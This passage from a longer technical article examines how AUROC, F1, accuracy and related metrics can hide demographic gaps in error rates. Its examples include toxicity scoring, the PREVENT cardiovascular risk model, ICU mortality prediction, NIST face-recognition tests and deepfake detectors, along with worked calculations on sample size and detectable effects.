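Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had already separated these kinds of pairs for a different purpose. They studied Perspective, a public tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. An early version had learned to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity, since people often use them in attacks. For each identity word, Borkan and colleagues compared comments containing the word (the subgroup) with all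 other comments (the background), using three AUROCs:

- Subgroup AUROC takes both comments from the subgroup. A low value means that the model has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments that contain the word.
- BPSN AUROC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup ones. A low value means that harmless comments with the word score too high, so false positives are likely.
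- BNSP AUROC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup ones. A low value means that toxic comments with the word score too low, so false negatives are likely.

The last two are cross-group AUROCs, with the background as the second group. Borkan and colleagues calculated all three on 77,000 simple sentences generated from templates, half of them toxic.

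| Word | Subgroup | BPSN | BNSP | BPSN in a later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The early version separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUROC of 0.98. But it usually gave a harmless sentence with the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it, which subgroup AUROC doesn't measure. Perspective's developers later added harmless training examples with such words, which raised the BPSN AUROC considerably but left it at 0.84 for "gay". The word "straight" had a slight problem in the opposite direction.

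Cross-group AUROCs can still miss a shift if positives and negatives are far apart. In one simulation, Borkan and colleagues raised a subgroup's scores by a small amount, and the three AUROCs were 1.0, 0.99 and 1.0. A threshold in the gap between positives and negatives would work for everyone, but one set higher or lower could produce very different error rates. To detect this, they compare positives with positives:

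average equality gap = ½ − P(background positive outscores subgroup positive).

The gap was 0.42 in the simulation, close to its maximum of 0.5. A second version compares negatives with negatives. Neither version nor the AUROCs detected a subgroup whose scores had the same average but were more spread out.

For PREVENT, it is also useful to separate mixed pairs by whether the man or the woman had the event first. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) compared men and women in a sample of about 20,000 patients using the concordance index, the chance that the person who has an event earlier also has the higher score. For atherosclerotic disease, the index was higher among women (0.801) than among men (0.698), but in mixed pairs it was lower when the woman had the event first (0.700) than when the man did (0.792). If a clinic gave scarce preventive care to the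 highest-ranked patients, a woman who needed it sooner than a man would lose out to him in 30% of such pairs, compared with 21% when the man needed it sooner.

### One value per group

The group-level AUROC combines within-group pairs with cross-group pairs in both directions. If a group makes up a share s of patients and has an average event rate, only s / (2 − s) of the pairs used to calculate its AUROC are within the group. This is about 3% for Black patients, 5% for Asian patients and 6% for Hispanic patients, but 53% for white patients. A small group's AUROC therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons with patients outside the group, and errors in those patients' scores can lower it too.

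As with COMPAS, cross-group comparisons also reflect real differences in risk. *Towards Fair Predictions* includes a model of mortality among 7,874 people aged 50 or over in a Minnesota county. With sex as a predictor, the model ranked the man as higher-risk in 80% of man-woman pairs in which he died first, but ranked the woman as higher-risk in only 43% of those in which she died first. When sex was removed as a predictor, the figures were 64% and 63%, and the values for same-sex pairs barely changed. The second model looks fairer by this measure, but it would underestimate men's risk if men had a higher death rate than women with the same test results.

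An example shows how the group-level AUROC combines risk and error. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients, everyone else has a ten-year risk of 4%, and doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. The AUROC is 0.78 both within the group and among everyone else, and scores follow the normal model from the earlier sections. The example varies only the group's true and predicted odds of disease relative to everyone else's.

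| True odds | Predicted odds | Group-level AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Same | Half | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Same | Double | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Half | Half | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Halving the group's predicted odds gives the same group-level AUROC as doubling them, although halving leaves most future patients untreated and doubling leads to unnecessary treatment for many people. The calibrated model in the last row has the highest group-level AUROC but one of the two lowest sensitivities. Its AUROC is highest because a real difference in risk makes the average cross-group pair easier to rank.

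In this example, a true difference in risk raises the group-level AUROC, so it would not explain why Asian and Hispanic patients have group-level AUROCs well below their within-group AUROCs. A large mismatch between scores and risk could explain the gap, but the survival results make that explanation doubtful.

### Survival and binary versions that disagree

Wang and colleagues also calculated a group-level concordance index, which accounts for the timing of events. It leaves out pairs in which one person's follow-up ended before the other's event.

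| | Group-level concordance (survival) | Group-level AUROC (binary) |
|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.630 | 0.825 |
| Asian | 0.840 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic | 0.841 | 0.710 |

PREVENT ranks publicly insured patients much less well than privately insured ones (0.816) by the survival version. It ranks them better than any racial or ethnic group in the first table by the binary version. The conclusions for Asian and Hispanic patients also reverse between the two versions. Within groups, the two versions give close values, at 0.683 and 0.676 for publicly insured patients.

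The group-level versions should be similar too. Events are so rare that about 99% of the survival pairs consist of one person with an event and one without, just as in the AUROC. For publicly insured patients, let f be the share of the AUROC pairs that the survival version keeps. Even if PREVENT ordered every omitted pair correctly,

0.825 = 0.630f + 1 × (1 − f), so f = 0.47.

The survival version would therefore have to omit at least 53% of the pairs. But if events are spread evenly over time and follow-up is similar across groups, it should omit only about a fifth, given the follow-up times in the test set.

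Another explanation fits the figures for Hispanic patients well. Suppose their scores are about 0.3 standard deviations lower than other people's and the within-group AUROC is 0.78 for everyone. The normal model then gives a cross-group AUROC of 0.71 for Hispanic positives against other negatives, and 0.84 for other positives against Hispanic negatives. These match the reported binary and survival values, so the binary and survival versions may each mostly reflect one direction, even though the definition includes both. An equal mix of the two directions would give about 0.78, with hardly any gap to explain. Anyone with access to the data could check this by reporting the two directions separately. Until then, the group-level figures are weak evidence that PREVENT works better or worse for any of these groups.

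### Ranking and the treatment threshold

Doctors use PREVENT's risk estimates as well as its ranking. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* notes that American guidelines use a risk threshold to decide who can start certain drugs, including GLP-1-based therapy. It also reports that PREVENT underestimates risk most for Black patients, uninsured patients and those on Medicaid. In Wang and colleagues' data, Black and white patients have almost the same within-group AUROC and almost the same group-level AUROC, so neither measure would give an auditor reason to look for this underestimation.

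Other evaluations have found the same contrast between ranking and calibration. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that PREVENT ranked patients consistently well across subgroups. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) reports that calibration in that study was worse in disadvantaged populations, and that the researchers advised health systems to check it in each subgroup, especially where a risk threshold guides treatment. In a study of 270,320 patients in four health systems, calibration varied widely between sociodemographic groups, according to the American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025).

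Even calibration does not give sensitivity directly, as the last row of the constructed example shows. *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator* reports sensitivity for 30,687 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. They had 2.25 times as many atherosclerotic events as PREVENT predicted, and PREVENT's sensitivity was 61.9%, compared with 76.0% for an older set of equations. An audit of Asian, Hispanic or publicly insured patients would need sensitivity at the treatment threshold. Wang and colleagues caution that their measure should not replace this kind of error analysis.

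## Intensive-care mortality models and the limits of F1

Unlike the PREVENT study, *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Cummins, Gerber and colleagues, 2025) reports sensitivity for each group. Its model uses the first 48 hours of data from intensive-care patients with a stroke caused by a blocked artery to predict who will later die in the hospital, so a positive case is a patient who died. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, and the test set has 698 patients, of whom 96 died.

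Cummins and colleagues judged the model fair between men and women because F1 and AUROC were similar. They also judged its AUROC fair across racial and ethnic groups. They gave sensitivity and precision by group but not the false positive rate. The number of deaths in each group makes it possible to reconstruct the missing counts:

| Group | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate | F1 | AUROC |
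|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 26 of 48 | 27 of 297 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.515 | 0.867 |
| Women | 29 of 48 | 34 of 305 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.523 | 0.853 |
| White | 29 of 53 | 33 of 402 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.504 | 0.852 |
| Black | 9 of 12 | 9 of 55 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.600 | 0.880 |
| Hispanic | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.571 | 0.913 |
| Asian | 2 of 3 | 0 of 13 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.800 | 0.974 |
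| Race unspecified | 13 of 26 | 16 of 109 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.473 | 0.838 |

AUROC and F1 miss little of the difference between men and women. The model's sensitivity was 6 percentage points higher for women, and its false-positive rate was 2 points higher. Both differences could easily be due to chance. But each group had only 48 deaths, so the data are also compatible with a sensitivity for women anywhere from 14 points lower than men's to 26 points higher.

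Cummins and colleagues observed that F1 and AUROC were higher for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, but warned that the groups were small. The Asian group had three deaths, and its F1 would have dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 if the model had missed one more of them. For Black patients, the higher F1 came with a false positive rate of 16%, twice the rate for white patients. Cummins and colleagues mention withdrawing maximum therapy as one decision that mortality predictions could inform. If doctors used the predictions that way, a false positive could lead them to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have survived.

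### How F1 counts errors

F1 can be written in a way that shows what it depends on:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1 / [1 + (FP + FN) / 2TP].

The only thing that matters is the number of errors per true positive, and a false alarm counts exactly as much as a miss. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 200 deaths:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged | 100 | 160 |
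| Deaths missed | 100 | 40 |
| Survivors flagged | 25 | 160 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| F1 | 0.615 | 0.615 |

The model makes 1.25 errors per true positive in both groups, so F1 is the same. Yet it misses half the deaths in the first group and a fifth in the second, and its false positive rates are 3% and 20%, respectively. F1 does penalize extreme imbalance between precision and sensitivity, because their harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A model with a precision of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.02 has an F1 of 0.04, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.51.

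*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that the number of true negatives can change arbitrarily without affecting F1. In the stroke data, the model correctly left 369 white survivors unflagged. Removing 300 of them from the test set would leave F1 for white patients at 0.504 but raise their false positive rate from 8% to 32%.

Ignoring true negatives makes sense for some tasks. *F* (2020), a paper on a transformed version of the measure, gives the example of a search engine, where the number of irrelevant documents correctly left out doesn't matter. In intensive care, the true negatives are the patients whom the model correctly predicted would survive, and they are most of the patients.

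The choice of positive class can change which group has the higher F1. Van Calster and colleagues note that F1 changes when the two outcome labels are swapped. With death as the positive class, the stroke model had a higher F1 for Black patients than for white patients. If survival were the positive class and every patient were classified as before, F1 would be 0.93 for white patients and 0.88 for Black patients. Sensitivity and specificity would swap values, and accuracy would stay the same.

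### How prevalence changes F1

F1 can also differ between groups whose error rates are identical. Writing π for prevalence and dividing the formula through by the number of positives gives

F1 = 2 × sensitivity / [1 + sensitivity + false positive rate × (1 − π) / π].

The last term grows as positives become rarer, because there are then more potential false alarms for each positive. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, F1 is 0.40 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.65 at 30%. A model with this sensitivity and specificity in two groups with these prevalences would satisfy equalized odds exactly and still have an F1 gap of 0.25. The gap reflects a real difference in precision, which is 0.28 in the first group and 0.60 in the second, but it doesn't mean that the model detects positives less well in the first group. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024)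 also derives that F1 falls with prevalence, in a setting where the error rates change too.

In the stroke study, F1 was higher for Black patients than for white patients entirely because their mortality was higher. In the test set, 18% of Black patients died, compared with 12% of white patients. If mortality among Black patients had been 12% and the model's error rates for them had stayed the same, their F1 would have been 0.50, the same as for white patients.

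F1 also hides how poorly the model did for patients of unspecified race. The model had lower sensitivity for them than for white patients and nearly twice the false positive rate. Their F1 was only 0.03 lower because their mortality was higher, at 19%. At the white patients' mortality rate, their F1 would have been 0.38 instead of 0.47.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for deaths and the F1 for survivors, does not depend on which class is labelled positive. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) explains that macro-F1 still depends on prevalence. Balanced accuracy, which does not depend on prevalence, is 0.73 for white patients and 0.68 for those of unspecified race, so it shows that gap better than F1 does. But because it averages sensitivity and specificity, it can also hide differences between groups when one has lower sensitivity but higher specificity.

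In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), a journal article with guidance for medical models, Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures for two properties. A measure should on average be best when a model gives the correct probabilities, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure with neither property.

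Still, F1 can reveal a failure that accuracy and AUROC miss. Cummins and colleagues also tested a random forest with default settings, which had an accuracy of 0.868 and an AUROC of 0.828 but correctly predicted only 12% of deaths. Its F1 was 0.20. Their preferred model correctly predicted 57% of deaths and had an F1 of 0.52, but its accuracy was only 0.854, lower than the random forest's and lower than the 0.862 they would have got by predicting that every patient would survive.

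### High accuracy with few deaths found

A larger study of the same database shows how this can mislead a comparison of fairness methods. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted deaths in intensive care with an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes measurements in time order. They trained it on 17,883 stays and tested it on 4,400, of which 494 (11.2%) ended in death. They used a threshold of 0.5 throughout and compared the original model with four modified versions:

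- One had no access to sensitive attributes.
- One used reweighting, which gives some training records more influence than others.
- One used temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by the same number. This leaves each score on the same side of 0.5, so it cannot change any decision at that threshold.
- One had its final layers retrained on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

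The reweighted model scored well on accuracy and AUROC, and its false positive rates were near zero in every group. But its median sensitivity was about 0.15 to 0.45 across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the other versions. Someone who checked only for equal false positive rates would have approved the model, because rates near zero cannot differ by much.

The following example uses round numbers close to these results and applies them to the whole test set. The AUROCs assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, as in earlier sections.

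| | Typical of the other versions | Typical of reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Deaths missed | 99 | 346 |
| Survivors flagged | 977 | 78 |
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Accuracy strongly favors the model that misses 70% of deaths. Survivors outnumber deaths by about eight to one, so avoiding 899 false alarms raises accuracy more than missing 247 more deaths lowers it. A hospital should prefer the first model if it considers a missed death more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The accuracy of 0.90 in the second column is barely better than the 0.89 that flagging nobody would give.

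AUROC and F1 each differ little between the two columns. The AUROCs match because the two pairs of error rates lie on nearly the same ROC curve. They also match the 0.86 that *An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV* (Gupta, Gallamoza and colleagues, 2022) reported for an LSTM predicting intensive-care deaths. The F1 values are close because higher precision again offsets lower sensitivity.

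### Reweighting or a different threshold?

The low sensitivity may be due more to the threshold than to reweighting. If scores are calibrated, patients who score 0.5 or more have at least a 50% risk of dying, so precision must be at least 0.5. The first column has a precision of 0.29, so a model with those error rates must overestimate risk. The second column is compatible with calibrated scores. The reweighted model may therefore have had more realistic probabilities, in which case a threshold of 0.5 was too high for it. Lowering the threshold could have raised its sensitivity to about the level of the others, with a similar rise in false alarms.

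Experiments on training data support the idea that changes in training can act like a score shift. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets after making positives and negatives equally common. AUROC fell by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, but the predicted risks were often very inaccurate.

One of Andersen and colleagues' models predicts death within 48 hours in intensive care, where 4.6% of cases were positive. Discarding negatives until the classes were equal multiplies the odds of death in the training data by 95.4/4.6, or about 21. A model trained on those data should overestimate the odds by a similar factor, and they found that it did, by a factor of about 24. AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. A threshold of 0.5 on the new scores roughly matches 0.05 on the old ones, so sensitivity at 0.5 would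 rise sharply even though the model ranks patients no better.

Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the threshold rather than changing the training data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method that creates synthetic positive cases, also concludes that tuning the threshold achieves the same change and leaves the probabilities intact. None of the 76 papers it searched used calibration to evaluate a method. Al Noman and colleagues do not describe in detail how they reweighted records, so the parallel with their results is plausible but unproven. They decline to rank the methods without a clinically meaningful threshold or a statement of how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

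Calibration may matter more than any single threshold in intensive care. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) argue in *KAISEN* that it should come first for mortality models, because doctors may use the probability itself when they allocate resources or discuss the goals of care with families. *Responsible AI for Sepsis Prediction* compares its mortality model across sex and age groups using only AUROC and a similar threshold-free measure based on precision and sensitivity. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* also checks calibration. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across racial groups, but calibration gaps exceeded 2 percentage points for Black patients and for those of other or unknown race. The paper recommends recalibration for both groups before the model is used.

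### A subgroup with five deaths

Al Noman and colleagues also evaluated the model with retrained final layers on all 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Sensitivity was only 0.40 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. Only five of the 106 patients in this group died, and the model flagged two of them.

A 95% Wilson interval shows how little five deaths can establish. For a rate p based on n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

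[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For a sensitivity of p = 0.40 measured on n = 5 deaths, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.77. If the model's true sensitivity for this group were 0.80, it would find two or fewer of five deaths about 6% of the time. The 30 subgroups had a median of five deaths each, so chance alone could easily produce one or two results this bad.

Al Noman and colleagues contrast this group with Black women on Medicare, for whom the model found 17 of 18 deaths. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference. This is weak evidence because the pair was picked from 30 subgroups, though it would be moderate if someone had planned only this comparison in advance. The AUROC for the group with five deaths is also imprecise, at 0.77 with a standard error of about 0.13 by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

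The same data provide much stronger evidence of another gap. The model correctly predicted 75% of 304 deaths among white patients and at least 109 of 116 (94%) among patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other", a difference with a z of about 4.4. The false positive rate was also higher in the "other" group, 0.28 against 0.21, so a shift in scores between the groups could explain part of the gap. But under the normal model, lowering the threshold for white patients until their false positive rate reached 0.28 would raise their sensitivity only to about 0.82. The mortality model therefore seems to separate deaths from survivors less well among white patients, who make up most of the test set.

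### How large a gap an audit can detect

Sensitivity is calculated only from positive cases, which here are deaths, so a larger group does not necessarily give a better estimate. Al Noman and colleagues' data include 81 Black men on Medicare and 106 women in the "other" insurance category, but more of the men died (11), so the sensitivity estimate for the men is more reliable.

Roy and colleagues turn this into a check that an auditor can run for each comparison. KAISEN is their procedure for auditing clinical models, which they tested on synthetic patients with 16 simulated diseases. It calculates a minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test would find 80% of the time at a significance level of 5%:

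minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[2p(1 − p) / n⁺],

where n⁺ is the number of positives in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. The table compares these values with the gaps in equalized odds that they observed, averaged over the diseases.

| Groups compared by | Positives in smallest group | Observed gap | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
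|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 149 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Insurance | 39 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 9 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance | 3 | 0.70 | 1.02 | Not tested |

The audit found no significant gap between age groups for any disease, but it could reliably detect only gaps of 0.33 or more, so it does not show that the model treated age groups equally. For race and insurance together, it could not reliably detect a gap of any size, because the minimum detectable effect is larger than 1, the largest possible gap.

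The formula gives only an approximate cut-off, as the significant results for race show. It assumes both groups have as few positives as the smallest one. If the other group is very large, the detectable gap is almost a third smaller. The equalized odds gap also includes false positive rates, which are calculated from many more patients.

With five deaths in each group, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.81, or about 0.57 if the comparison group is very large. Cummins and colleagues had 48 deaths in each sex. At their model's overall sensitivity of 0.57, the smallest gap between men and women they could reliably have detected was about 0.28. Detecting a gap of 0.10 at Roy and colleagues' reference rate would require about 330 deaths in each group. At the mortality in Al Noman and colleagues' test set, that means about 2,900 patients per group.

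Published confidence intervals can obscure this limit. Cummins and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.569 to 0.575 for their model's overall sensitivity, but with 96 deaths, the Wilson interval is 0.47 to 0.67. They resampled the test set 1,000 times, and the width of their interval matches the uncertainty in the average of those 1,000 results. That uncertainty shrinks as the number of resamples grows and does not measure how much sensitivity would vary in new patients.

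Tiny groups can also determine the result of an audit that reports only the largest gap between any two groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) found an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the maximum, for a model trained on COMPAS data. Excluding the groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together contained eight of the 1,235 people in the test set, reduced the gap to 0.296.

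Dropping small groups makes the number more stable, but then nobody checks how the model treats their members. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which compares how often a model gives each group a negative prediction, notes that tests on a group of only a few people may never be conclusive, however large the observed gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and reporting their counts, confidence intervals and minimum detectable effects. Auditors can then collect more data or pool similar groups. If they suspect harm in a group that is still too small to test, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how the hospital acts on its predictions.

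## Face recognition: one threshold for everyone at very low error rates

Tests of face recognition usually have enough cases, because researchers can compare each photo with thousands of others. But these systems operate at false positive rates thousands of times lower than those of the medical models, and AUROC barely reflects performance at such low rates.

One-to-one face verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone or uses an automatic passport gate. A neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the software compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. A score that reaches the threshold counts as a match. Each case is a pair of photos. Positive cases, called genuine pairs, show the same person, and negative cases, called impostor pairs, show two different people.

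Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested such systems for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They use the field's own names for the two error rates:

- **False match rate (FMR):** the share of impostor pairs that score at or above the threshold. This is the false positive rate.
- **False non-match rate (FNMR):** the share of genuine pairs that score below the threshold. This is one minus sensitivity.

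An operator usually decides what false match rate it can accept, then sets the threshold to meet it. Grother and colleagues chose a target of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. For each algorithm, they scored 93 million impostor pairs of American police mugshots and took the lowest threshold that kept the false match rate at or below the target. At most about 2,800 of those pairs could reach the threshold.

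The same threshold then applies to everyone. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that this is because a system usually cannot adjust itself to the person in the photo, which also rules out group-specific thresholds in most cases. It adds that similarity scores are not probabilities, so an auditor cannot check their calibration directly.

### What NIST found in 2019

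The 2019 report covered 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, and 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. In its largest test, Grother and colleagues ran 126 verification algorithms on 195 billion impostor pairs, drawn from photos of people born in 24 countries who had applied for immigration benefits.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. For one algorithm, the false match rate among people of the same sex and country was about 50 times as high for Vietnam (0.0024) as for Poland (0.000046). Rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, though some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

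In the mugshots, Black people tended to have more false matches than white people but the lowest false non-match rates of any group. A shift towards higher scores would produce this pattern. Asian people and American Indians tended to have more of both errors than white people, which a score shift alone cannot explain. Grother and colleagues caution that the differences in false non-matches might come from the time between photos, since aging makes two photos of one person less alike.

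The choice of impostor pairs matters as much as the choice of threshold. Grother and colleagues set the threshold on random pairs, many of which differ in sex, age or ethnicity and are easy to tell apart. Someone using a stolen passport would more likely pick one whose owner looked similar. Within each country, restricting the pairs to people of the same sex and age raised the false match rate to more than ten times the rate for random pairs. A system with an advertised false match rate of 0.00003 can therefore be much less secure against a realistic impostor, and the gap varies by group.

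### The newest figures

NIST has continued these tests in *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables were last updated in March 2025. It compares false match rates across 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, it gives the lowest and highest group rates, their ratio and several measures of spread. It attributes the gaps to one group's score distribution being shifted relative to another's, possibly because the training data contained too few people from the shifted group.

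The page gives the two error rates at different thresholds, although the 2019 report recommended using the same one for both. Its false match table uses a threshold with an overall false match rate of 0.00003. Its false non-match table uses a stricter threshold, with an overall false match rate of 0.00001, and lower-quality airport photos. Readers therefore cannot combine the tables to see whether a group with more false matches also has fewer false non-matches.

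In June, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) presented newer results for a single algorithm. The threshold was again set for a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, and each pair was two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country.

| Country of birth | Impostor pairs per false match |
|---|---|
| Poland | 24,000 |
| India | 3,700 |
| Mexico | 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1,550 |

A false match was 15 times as likely for two Ghanaian men as for two Polish men. This gap is smaller than the fiftyfold gap from 2019, but the algorithms and age groups differ, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

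The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, objected that such gaps look large only in relative terms. It noted that nearly all country pairings in the 2019 data had a false match rate below 1%, except those involving Somalia. However, only 24 of the 576 pairings match a country with itself, and false matches are much rarer when the countries differ. A rate of 1% would also be more than 300 times the target.

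Small rates matter most when a system searches a database, because each search involves many comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of N people is

1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ.

Based on Grother's figures, searching for a man's photo in a database of 1,000 men of his age group and country has a 4% chance of producing a false match if he is Polish and a 48% chance if he is Ghanaian. Some search algorithms do not compare the photo with each database entry independently, so their error rates need separate tests.

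In one example from NIST's tests of database searches, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women. Part of that gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of people in the database from the same group as the person being searched for, the database accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60.

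### Why AUROC hardly changes

The operator of a passport gate may care only about false positive rates below 0.001. Because the ROC plot is 1 unit wide and 1 unit high, the strip covering those rates has an area of at most 0.001. Two groups could therefore have very different sensitivities throughout the strip and still have AUROCs within 0.001 of each other.

The following example uses normally distributed scores and the same threshold of 4.265 for every group. Compared with the baseline group, one group has higher scores only for impostor pairs, and the other has higher scores for all pairs.

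| | Baseline | Higher impostor scores | All scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor scores | N(0, 1) | N(1.175, 1) | N(1.175, 1) |
| Genuine scores | N(7, 1) | N(7, 1) | N(8.175, 1) |
| False match rate | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| False non-match rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
| AUROC | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Partial AUROC, false positive rate up to 0.001 | 0.9997 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |
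| False non-match rate if each group's false match rate is 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.003 |

In a million impostor attempts, the system would wrongly accept about 10 in the baseline group and 1,000 in each of the others. All three AUROCs round to 1.0000. In the group where all scores are higher, the AUROC is exactly the baseline value, because shifting all scores equally doesn't change it. In the group where only impostor scores are higher, the model separates impostor pairs from genuine pairs less well, but the AUROC falls by just 0.00002.

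Partial AUROC addresses the rounding problem by measuring only the part of the curve that matters. For false positive rates from 0 to f, it is

partial AUROC = (1/f) ∫₀ᶠ sensitivity(u) du,

where u is the false positive rate. Dividing by f makes it the average sensitivity over that range. In the example, it falls from 0.9997 to 0.991 when only impostor scores are higher, so the average share of missed genuine pairs rises from 0.03% to 0.9%.

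Partial AUROC still depends only on the order of the scores within each group, so it is identical for the baseline group and the group whose scores are all higher, despite the hundredfold gap in false matches. Reporting each group's sensitivity at the same false positive rate has the same weakness, as the last row shows, because it implicitly gives each group its own threshold. Grother and colleagues criticize most academic studies for doing this, since real systems use a fixed threshold, so the false match rate varies. To find the gap, an auditor has to report both error rates for each group at the threshold the system uses.

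### Deepfake detectors

AUROC can also miss large gaps at ordinary error rates. In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine detectors of deepfakes, which are faces that AI has generated or altered. A positive is a fake, so a false positive is a real face labeled as fake. They trained the detectors on one data set and tested them on others, including DFDC, which provided 63,225 images from six groups defined by sex and race. They trained their own detector, also called FairReL, to treat the groups more equally.

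| Detector | Lowest and highest group AUROC on DFDC | Largest gap in false positive rate or sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| GenD | 0.658 to 0.679 | 0.41 |
| Xception | 0.593 to 0.616 | 0.37 |
| FairReL | 0.663 to 0.674 | 0.30 |

GenD's AUROCs differ by only 0.02 between groups, but at the shared threshold one of its error rates differs by 41 percentage points. Under the normal model, a gap that large would require a score shift of at least 1.1 standard deviations.

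The last column gives the larger of two gaps, so GenD's gap of 0.41 could be in false positives or in sensitivity. Lu and colleagues also add up how far each group's false positive rate is from the overall rate, and the total for GenD is 51 points. With six groups, the highest and lowest false positive rates must therefore be at least 10 points apart. In another comparison, they found that Xception wrongly flagged real Black women more than three times as often as real white men. Its AUROCs for these two groups differed by less than 0.03 on both the training data set and DFDC.

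The four detectors with AUROC gaps below 0.013 all had smaller error-rate gaps than the five with AUROC gaps above 0.018. AUROC therefore gave a reasonable idea of which detectors had smaller differences between groups, but someone who saw only an AUROC gap of 0.02 would not have guessed that an error rate could differ by 0.41.

The threshold also transferred badly. Lu and colleagues set it to detect 90% of fakes in the training data set, but a detector called Effort found only 60.5% of the fakes in DFDC. Its balanced accuracy of 0.584 implies that it also flagged 44% of real faces as fake.

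### Is the gap an accident of the threshold?

Someone defending a system might reply that any single threshold is arbitrary, and that a slightly different one could have given a smaller gap. A threshold sweep tests this by recalculating the error rates at many thresholds. For groups A and B from the first section, whose scores differ only by a shift of 0.5, a sweep gives these results:

| Threshold | Gap in false positive rate | Gap in sensitivity | Ratio of false positive rates |
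|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 3.7 |
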